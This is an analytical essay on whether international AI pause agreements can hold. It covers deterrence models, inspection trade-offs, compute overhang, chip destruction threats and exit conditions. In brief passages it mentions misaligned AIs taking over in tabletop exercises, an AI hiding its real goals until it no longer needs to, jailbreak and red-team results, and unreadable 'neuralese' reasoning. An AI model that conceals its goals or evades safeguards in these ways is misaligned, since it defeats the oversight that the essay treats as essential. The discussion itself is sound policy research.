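Economists usually describe the temptation to cheat as a prisoners' dilemma. Two states each choose whether to pause AI development or advance. Both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do best by advancing while the other paused, and worst by pausing while the other advanced. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts illustrative numbers on what a state gets in each case.

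| | The other state pauses | The other state advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | Cooperation, C = 2.5 | Waiting while the rival advances, S = 0.6 |
| **It advances** | Successful breakout, T = 3.2 | Race, R = 1.0 |

A state does better by advancing whatever the other state does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Without an agreement, both states therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both held back.

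Some researchers doubt that a race to superintelligence has this structure. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it is a trust dilemma, because superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather pause as long as the other does too. A mutual pause and a race are then both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each description applies. In its model, a state that races is more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case everyone suffers. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that a state should race regardless of its rival if losing control is less than about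 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, it should do whatever its rival does. Above 8.9 times, it should pause even if its rival races.

Most people would put human extinction well above 1.6. But a government can't observe how its rival weighs these outcomes, and leaders who think the danger is exaggerated may still see a prisoners' dilemma. An agreement that works only between governments that share the same fears would be weak, so it makes sense to design for the prisoners' dilemma.

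### Inspections that reveal too much

The obvious solution is to allow inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. They prove that if inspections revealed only whether the first state was arming, some deal would always be possible, even if that state could arm very fast and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn about cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal. Until any cheating began, both states would save the cost of an arms race.

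An inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of openness satisfies both conditions, and then the states can't make a deal even though both would benefit from one. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

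Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office in charge of hiding it also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

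Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

Negotiators sometimes find ways to verify a ban without exposing too many military secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials later realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see their most sensitive factories. A more limited inspection plan made the 1987 INF Treaty possible. It included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

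The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But because there are only a few cases, they are better evidence that the trade-off can prevent a deal than of how often it does.

For AI, the trade-off depends on what inspectors need to see. Counting chips and measuring a building's power supply reveals few secrets, but checking what the chips are doing could expose algorithms, model weights or military work. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder at sites that civilian companies own and that hold few other secrets. That is more encouraging for purely commercial data centres than for those that also serve the armed forces. They suggest that a neutral third party could do the monitoring, but the international inspectors in Iraq didn't stay neutral. AI Futures Project wants to develop AI auditors that examine private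 information without passing it on, which would be closer to the sensor at the missile factory.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan's model connects the quality of monitoring to the time available for a response. Inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, so their chance of discovering it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other state restarts its own programme and both end up in a race, worth R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. A state that complies gets C, so cheating doesn't pay if

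e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

which is the same as

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With the payoffs in the table, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, inspectors need a rate of about 0.032 findings a month, which gives them only a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. Successful cheating gains 0.7 over compliance and failed cheating loses 1.5, so the simpler deterrence formula introduced earlier, G/(G + L), also gives 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

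This much monitoring makes cheating a bad bet, but a government that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time. To lower that to 10%, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as this level of monitoring produces.

Better monitoring also costs more. Each state pays η for each unit of m, and it signs only if cooperation is still worth more than a race after it has paid. That requires

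m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27, so neither state will accept monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring can deter cheating and be acceptable to both states only if the response window is at least ξη/(C − R), or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Even with a longer window, a race remains possible, because a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

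### Why the window shrinks although nobody cheats

In Gan's main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower does some research of its own, but at first 81% of its progress comes from what it learns from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

During an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their AI models, so the gap between them stays the same. But their factories and suppliers keep delivering chips, and Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as it could have on the first day, and closes the same gap sooner.

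| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, when the value of cooperation falls below 1.0. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. A comparison of the two countries' best models would show no change throughout this period.

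A fixed inspection standard would also fail. Inspectors who could reliably find a breakout within ten months would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions to see how long the agreement can last.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
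| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never starts |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months. A breakout that started after 31.8 months wouldn't have time to succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.

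The main example assumes that the leader can restart as soon as inspectors report a violation, which looks optimistic. An American assessment of how to verify START, a nuclear treaty, listed three tasks, which were collecting information, deciding whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. A government could easily take two months to judge the violation and ready its countermeasures, especially if the evidence was ambiguous. In Gan's example, a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months. Preparing the response before anyone cheats may therefore be as valuable as better sensors.

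Safety research helps by making cooperation worth more. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns half as much about safety as the leader. If the agreement requires it to match the leader, the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause falls by about a third. A cut of that size would raise C from 2.5 to 2.6, so both countries would have less reason to cheat and would accept more monitoring. But inspectors would have to check that the research was about safety, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects to be very difficult because most research will probably improve both safety and capability.

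The result for similar rivals matters most for the United States and China. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits more from new chips. In the main example, the follower's own research goes as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Gan also tries higher percentages, while reducing what the follower learns from the leader so that its initial speed stays the same. The agreement lasts eight months at about 7% and two and a half months at about 18%.

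Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling implies that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which is at least a tenth of what the United States had. By that measure, the agreement would last between two and a half and eight months. This comparison is rough because neither country uses all its compute for frontier research, but it suggests that 18.9 months is an overestimate.

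Unequal stakes can also shorten the agreement. If both countries expect the leader to end up with 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9.

### How much depends on guesses

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. Several other inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which took "the better part of a week" to produce. *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It offers other figures only as examples, including an 18-month transition from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best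 human experts. Gan's main finding is that a fixed gap takes less and less time to close as long as the compute available to a cheater keeps growing, and this finding requires much less precise inputs.

Gan's assumed monitoring cost strongly affects the date and looks too high. At the start of the pause, monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperation. Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspections is typically negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and Plan A expects its monitoring devices to add at most 1% to the cost of a new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window would be about three weeks and the agreement could last for the whole pause.

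But Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the danger of revealing secrets. After two years, inspectors would need to detect breakouts at twice the rate, which probably means seeing more of what each data centre does. The amount a government can safely reveal doesn't rise to match. Even if monitoring took few resources, an agreement could eventually fail because inspectors would have to see more than either side could allow. Spending more on inspections wouldn't solve that, but ways to check a computation without exposing it might.

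The main example also assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for three years, the leader then restarts with much more compute and is still first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. If finishing first is all that counts, the follower therefore has no reason to attempt a breakout. A breakout is worth attempting only if the follower can use a temporary lead, perhaps for a military advantage, before the leader recovers.

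When countries start out equal, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the window is zero unless a breakout requires a substantial lead. The agreement can't start if a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, but it lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead would be, and it may depend on how quickly AI is speeding up research at the time.

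### When retaliation is too dangerous to threaten

Deterrence also requires the other state to respond once it learns about a breakout. It might impose sanctions or sabotage data centres, but in Gan's model it can only restart its own programme or keep waiting. It restarts if the value of racing (R) is greater than the value of waiting (S). In the main example R is 1.0 and S is 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible.

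Those payoffs assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but the chance is 80% in the scenario from which Gan takes the catch-up times. At 80%, the value of a race falls to −0.2, which is worse than waiting. The leader would then rather let the follower win than join a race that would probably kill everyone. A follower that understands this can cheat without fear of retaliation, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

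Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and that the agreement then holds until month 10.4. For the first six months, the agreement would have to depend on something other than deterrence. In a much safer scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperation that the agreement lasts only about three days. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 5.3.

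In another model, extreme danger makes restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rival companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a slower, fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced company goes beyond what is safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

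If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is intermediate, each can keep to a safe pace because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. This works only if neither can hide its new models long enough to build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk is high, both can keep to a safe pace however long new models stay hidden, because going faster is a bad choice even if the rival never responds.

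The models' results differ mainly because of their assumptions about how dangerous it is to cheat alone. The company in Fudenberg and Koh's model takes on the full risk of disaster by pulling ahead. In Gan's main example, a lone breakout has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, half the risk of a race, and a successful cheater gains control of everything. If the risk of a lone breakout were above 34%, cheating would be worth less than cooperation for either country. Extreme danger therefore makes an agreement fragile if it comes mostly from two countries racing, and sturdier if one secret project is nearly as dangerous. Evidence that a lone project could lose control of its AI might deter some governments that inspectors couldn't.

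### What slower chip growth would do

Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but governments that controlled the chip factories could slow it. The effect is easiest to calculate for two equal countries. Let γ be the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half that of compute. A country that starts cheating d months into the pause, and needs w months to gain a decisive lead, does an amount of research proportional to

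e^(γd) × (e^(γw) − 1)/γ

Suppose a decisive lead requires as much research as a country would have done in the first 12 months at the original growth rate. Setting w to the critical window of 6.89 months then gives the last month in which the agreement holds.

| Compute doubles every | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 28 |
| 24 months | 60 |
| Never, because the stock stays constant | No limit, as the window stays at 17 months |

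In the example with a leader and a follower, lengthening the doubling time from six months to a year would move the date from month 18.9 to about month 42, after the planned end of the pause.

Better methods would undo much of this. If they improve threefold a year and count in the same way as extra compute, they have the same effect as compute doubling every seven and a half months. The agreement between equals would then fail after about 17 months even with no new chips, so a chip cap also needs a limit on research.

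It also matters which chips a cheater would use. Gan assumes the cheater has its country's whole research capacity, which fits a government that takes over data centres already under inspection. Inspectors ought to notice such a takeover quickly. A cap on chip production would do little against a hidden project, whose stock of chips wouldn't be growing anyway, but it would give other countries more time to respond to an open breakout.

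Plan A adds chips at inspected sites, and if either government seized them, the other would have less time to respond. To address this, AI Futures Project would rely on each side's ability to destroy the other's chips. MIRI's draft also allows the stock of inspected chips to grow.

A production cap would reduce chipmakers' sales and leave people with less computing power for the models they could still legally use. In Gan's terms, that lowers C, which makes cheating more tempting and reduces what governments will pay for monitoring. If lengthening the doubling time to a year cut C from 2.5 to 2.3 and nothing else changed, the agreement between equals would fail after about 10 months, sooner than with no cap.

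## How a pause ends, by collapse or by plan

Chips that pile up during a pause, which researchers call a compute overhang, make cheating faster. In Gan's deterrence model, they cut the follower's catch-up time by more than half within two years. They also make a collapse more dangerous, because if an agreement breaks down after holding for years, developers can restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. The parties can also end an agreement on purpose once they think AI development has become safe enough, but they would need a way to decide when that is.

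### How much faster a late race would be

In July 2026, Tom Davidson applied the overhang argument to Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in the newsletter of the research group Forethought. Plan A holds back better algorithms from about 2030, when AI is close to taking over AI research, while factories keep making chips. In its scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year through 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. The stock therefore grows roughly 100-fold between the start of 2030 and the start of 2033. It grows nearly 100-fold again by 2040, assuming it grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year after 2033.

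Davidson combines this with an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so a collapse in 2033 would make the explosion about 25 times as fast (5 × 5). A collapse in 2040, after four tenfold steps, would make it about 600 times as fast (5^4 = 625). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

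The answer for 2040 depends heavily on the fivefold estimate, because the calculation raises it to the fourth power. AI Futures Project's best guess for hidden projects was six, with a range from 3.5 to 8. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives an estimate of about 3.2.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | A year's explosion would take, in 2033 | In 2040 |
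|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

Five weeks would still be alarmingly fast. But nobody has seen how a 10,000-fold increase in compute affects research, and some work, such as a series of experiments that each depend on the last, takes time however many chips are available. If such work made up just 5% of the original year, the explosion would take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, so the chips added after 2033 would make much less difference.

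The growth in chips is uncertain too. With the fivefold estimate, the scenario's range of growth rates for the later years gives a speed-up of 240 to 1,600 times in 2040. Those rates assume the scenario's economic boom, and the overhang would probably be smaller without it.

Kokotajlo doesn't dispute the basic problem. In a podcast interview from the same month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says companies that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

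Published algorithms would also accumulate, including ones governments had judged too dangerous to use, and a government that left the deal could use all of them at once. More countries would have enough chips for their own intelligence explosion. Davidson worries that one of them might break the deal only because it expected another to do so first.

How much this counts against a pause depends on how dangerous a race would have been without one. Let r be the chance of catastrophe in a race today, k the chance in a race after a collapse, and f the chance if the plan runs to its end. If the deal collapses with probability c, the pause reduces the total risk only if

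ck + (1 − c)f < r

Take c as 50%, close to the Plan A team's estimate. Someone who puts r at 75%, k at 99% and f at 10% gets a total of about 55% with the pause, clearly better than 75% without it. Someone who puts them at 10%, 30% and 5% gets 17.5% with the pause, worse than 10% without it, and should prefer no pause. The second person might believe, for example, that a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion in 2030. In that case, the overhang would create the danger the deal was meant to avoid.

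Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15% risk of catastrophe under Plan A implies that he is fairly relaxed about the deal collapsing. If half of all such deals collapse, the average risk after a collapse can be at most 30%, even if every catastrophe follows a collapse.

### Safety work in the meantime

A pause could make a later race less danger­ous if researchers used the time well. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, danger comes from each month that a capable AI is in use and from each step up in capability. Going faster increases neither, but a fast intelligence explosion is dangerous because it leaves little time for safety research. Research done during a pause can make up for that if it still works on stronger models. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on AI Futures Project's judgements. At that rate, a company that put all its compute into safety would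 halve the danger every 2.9 months and reduce it 57-fold in about 17 months.

More chips can even help. In the model, compute quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the others for safety research. A policy built on this idea reduces the modeled risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But the company keeps to the original schedule only because a regulator requires it, and if the deal collapses, the company can use all those chips in the race. Also, nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

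Some pauses would also produce more safety research than others. AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs after the United States and China have agreed in principle to something like Plan A. In one, the governments cut the compute used for AI development but didn't open up the research. Few people could work with the models, and after a couple of years they had made little progress on alignment. Then a new administration lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls a similar outcome in roughly two of the exercises. The players decide what happens, so the results can't show how likely a collapse is, but one could plausibly begin with an ordinary change of government.

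### Destroying the extra chips

Plan A's main answer to the overhang is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal failed, the United States and China could each destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. Each country would keep about as many chips as it had before the deal, in storage that the other couldn't reach.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and would use both. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each country could also build its new data centres where the other could seize them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If Chinese troops moved to seize an American site, its staff would presumably wreck the chips to keep China from getting them. He thinks such a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

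This kind of threat gives a state a way to answer a breakout without joining a race that might kill everyone, which is its only option in the deterrence model. But the threat has to be carried out quickly. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, a delay of a few days might let the cheating state finish much of it, or copy the model weights and algorithms somewhere safe before losing its data centres. Davidson adds that the state could secretly disable the shutdown codes or send troops to defend the sites.

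Kokotajlo expects quick detection because Plan A's open research would include live logs. Monthly audits would leave a developer a month to cheat. Live logs should catch a company that reports honestly but takes a dangerous risk. They would do less against a government that had tampered with the monitoring, the case that worries Davidson.

If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Neither country alone could then stop a European breakout, and China could join Europe in a breakout that the United States couldn't stop.

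Davidson's main doubt is whether governments would carry out the threat to destroy a cheating country's chips. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage countries from punishing a cheater, because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the cheater could soon rebuild.

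Retaliation would be especially unattractive for China. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. If only the stored chips were left, China would have 8% and the United States 80%, so China would fall from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it. If the other chips were not destroyed, however, a collapse would leave China much stronger than it is today, since its chips would have multiplied about 25,000-fold and America's about 4,400-fold. Davidson considers this a serious drawback of Plan A because he thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a global dictator.

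Suppose a government thinks a rival's breakout has a probability q of causing a disaster in which it would lose D, and that it would lose E by retaliating. It should retaliate only if q is greater than E/D. If E is 5% of D, any chance of disaster above one in twenty justifies retaliating. If its economy comes to depend on AI and E rises to 40% of D, it would tolerate a breakout with a one-in-three chance of disaster. The threat of retaliation therefore becomes less credible as the economy depends more on AI and the overhang grows.

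Kokotajlo wants the economic cost of destroying data centres to be high, so that no government does it over a tariff dispute. He also accepts that governments might not go through with it. In his example, researchers have made real progress on alignment, a new American president is keen on AI, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead and everyone hopes for the best. He considers even this better than the present course, because experts would have had years to examine the companies' arguments.

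That is a reasonable defence of the plan if the danger really has fallen, but it doesn't help a government that is badly frightened and unsure what it is seeing. Radar can show that missiles are coming, whereas experts might argue for weeks about whether a research programme has become an intelligence explosion. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then ruin much of the world economy.

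### Capping chips instead

Governments could avoid most of the overhang by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal failed, companies would have to spend time building data centres before they could race at full speed.

This approach has its own dangers. Kokotajlo suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to be misaligned than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips can also make safer methods practical. If a safer method needs ten times as much compute, a world with rapidly growing data centres can have enough for it within a year or two. With a fixed stock of chips, using the method would slow everything down tenfold.

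People already use one such method when they read and check a reasoning model's intermediate steps. More efficient models might reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson agrees that giving up readable reasoning would be a big loss. But he thinks governments could limit leaks to hidden projects by favouring algorithms that work only at large scale and by designing software to run badly on the chips those projects have.

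Davidson still leans towards starting with a chip cap, because governments could relax it later, whereas they would find it very hard to scrap valuable data centres. This argument seems only half right, because a government that let algorithms advance first couldn't take back what researchers had discovered. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, and Kokotajlo says he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres.

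A regime could also limit both. MIRI's draft agreement would do so if it stopped the stock of inspected chips from growing, but it allows that growth. If a regime that limited both collapsed, the world would be roughly where it was at the start, plus whatever safety research had been done in the meantime. But safety researchers would have had less compute and only old models to study, and the benefits lost in any long halt would be lost here too.

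### Conditions for ending a pause on purpose

Negotiators planning how a pause should end can't copy the terms from an older treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the terms of eight cases: the START and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the two treaties against the spread and possession of nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None includes a test for ending the treaty because it has succeeded. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

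Finke imagines that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit training compute, and asks what condition should allow them to raise the limit. Finke grades seven options and ranks four properties that a good condition should have. First, it should be accurate, meaning that parties meet it only when the risk has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy the wording without making AI safer. Second, it should leave governments enough control over their own affairs that they don't feel driven to cheat. Third, it should be easy to verify, and fourth, it should preferably have worked in earlier treaties.

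| What would allow the limit to rise | Accuracy | National control | Ease of verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set condition, only consent of all parties | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
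| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Some of these grades look too high. A clean incident record may be easy to check, but it is weak evidence of how AI would behave without the limits, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

Progress in safety is the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. A treaty that used the first result as its exit condition would have raised the limit too soon.

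A council of experts could make the judgement instead, but governments might refuse to sign a treaty that let the council overrule them. Some governments would be more cautious than the council and others less. They might also disagree about which risks matter, as when a government fears mass unemployment and the council cares mainly about extinction.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties themselves would have to accept the proposal. If they hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

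The weakness of this design is that a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to run out. Companies could also prepare for the expiry date. At the growth rate in Plan A's scenario, the world's stock of chips would grow a thousandfold in five years, which by Davidson's arithmetic would make an intelligence explosion 125 times as fast. Finke would like the limit to rise gradually, which would prevent a sudden race, but only if the parties could agree. The five-year period seems much safer with a cap on chips.

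A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke mainly worries that a country outside the agreement might get enough chips to catch up and start to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out. Even without the clause, international law would let a state leave in limited cases after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

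MIRI's draft agreement has no end date and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. A longer notice period would give the other parties more time to respond, but also give a government in a hurry more reason to cheat. A two-week intelligence explosion could finish well within the notice period, so the notice protects the other parties only if their inspectors can stay until it expires.

Even clear conditions might not bind anyone when the time came. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has suggested agreeing in advance on events that would make governments more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* supports the idea but questions who would honour the agreement, since people have often rushed past supposed red lines in AI. Companies that had waited years to resume development would put the same pressure on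 any condition for ending a pause.

### A decade or several

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Both teams think a few months would be far too short. Kokotajlo's main reason is that a misaligned AI might hide its real goals until it no longer needed to, so researchers couldn't simply find and fix each failure as it appeared. They might have to stop several times and start again with a different design.

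*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who objects to the plan's reliance on AI researchers because he expects people working with AIs on alignment to arrive at wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In his view, Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to a full shutdown.

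The two sides also disagree about how long a deal would last. Suppose a planned finish has a 20% chance of catastrophe and a race after a collapse has a 90% chance. If a deal has an even chance of lasting ten years, it has about a 7% chance of failing in any one year. Waiting another year then adds about five percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if a year of research lowers the risk of the planned finish by more than that. If the deal has an even chance of lasting fifty years, a reduction of about one percentage point is enough.

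Kokotajlo accepts this dependence. He says he would have a strong reason to support something much closer to a shutdown if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades. He would want something faster if even a ten-year slowdown required America simply to trust the Chinese government. A growing overhang is another reason to finish sooner, because it makes a collapse more dangerous every year. Governments that wanted the option of waiting for decades would therefore have good reason to cap chips from the start.

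## When limits must also bind trusted developers

Governments that limit AI development will want to make exceptions, most obviously for trusted developers, meaning companies or state programmes they regard as responsible. An exempt developer could keep working on the most capable models to study how they fail, build defences against misuse and keep its country ahead. The exemption would be simple to write into national law, but other governments would have to tolerate it, and the developer would have to keep control of what it built.

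### The case for letting careful developers stay ahead

The United States could pursue this idea without a treaty, by using export controls to hold China back while leaving responsible American companies free to lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, recommends roughly this. Anthropic thought American models were then at least several months ahead, and that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

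Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have excellent researchers, but in Anthropic's view they stay close to American developers only because they smuggle American chips, rent them in other countries and copy American models through distillation. Better enforcement could restrict all three.

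A long lead would then leave time for safety work. When rivals are close, companies rush releases and governments hesitate to regulate. A developer that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on testing. It may have more than a year, because in Gan's model a follower that progresses mainly by copying slows down as it gets closer to the leader.

Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. A limit that slowed careful developers while less careful ones caught up could make the world less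 safe.

Anthropic would profit from this policy, but some people with no AI company to protect want to go further. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would cheat while the United States complied, because American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear agreements as precedents. They also argue that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. A former State Department expert on arms control, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), also thinks China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety.

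If Dodge and Hochberg are right, a mutual limit would in practice exempt China. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and have the United States develop AI as quickly as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weaker on verification. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights, talent or electricity, but their own policy needs officials to trace chips through smugglers and cloud companies. Officials who could trace enough chips to keep them from China could also count many of them for a treaty. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on these bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years, so a lead that depends on it is temporary.

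*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how many times more compute the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use. The estimate gives a sense of how temporary the US lead is.

| American export controls | China struggles to make its own chips | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
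| Strict and well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls help in both cases, but they produce an overwhelming lead only if China's chip industry disappoints.

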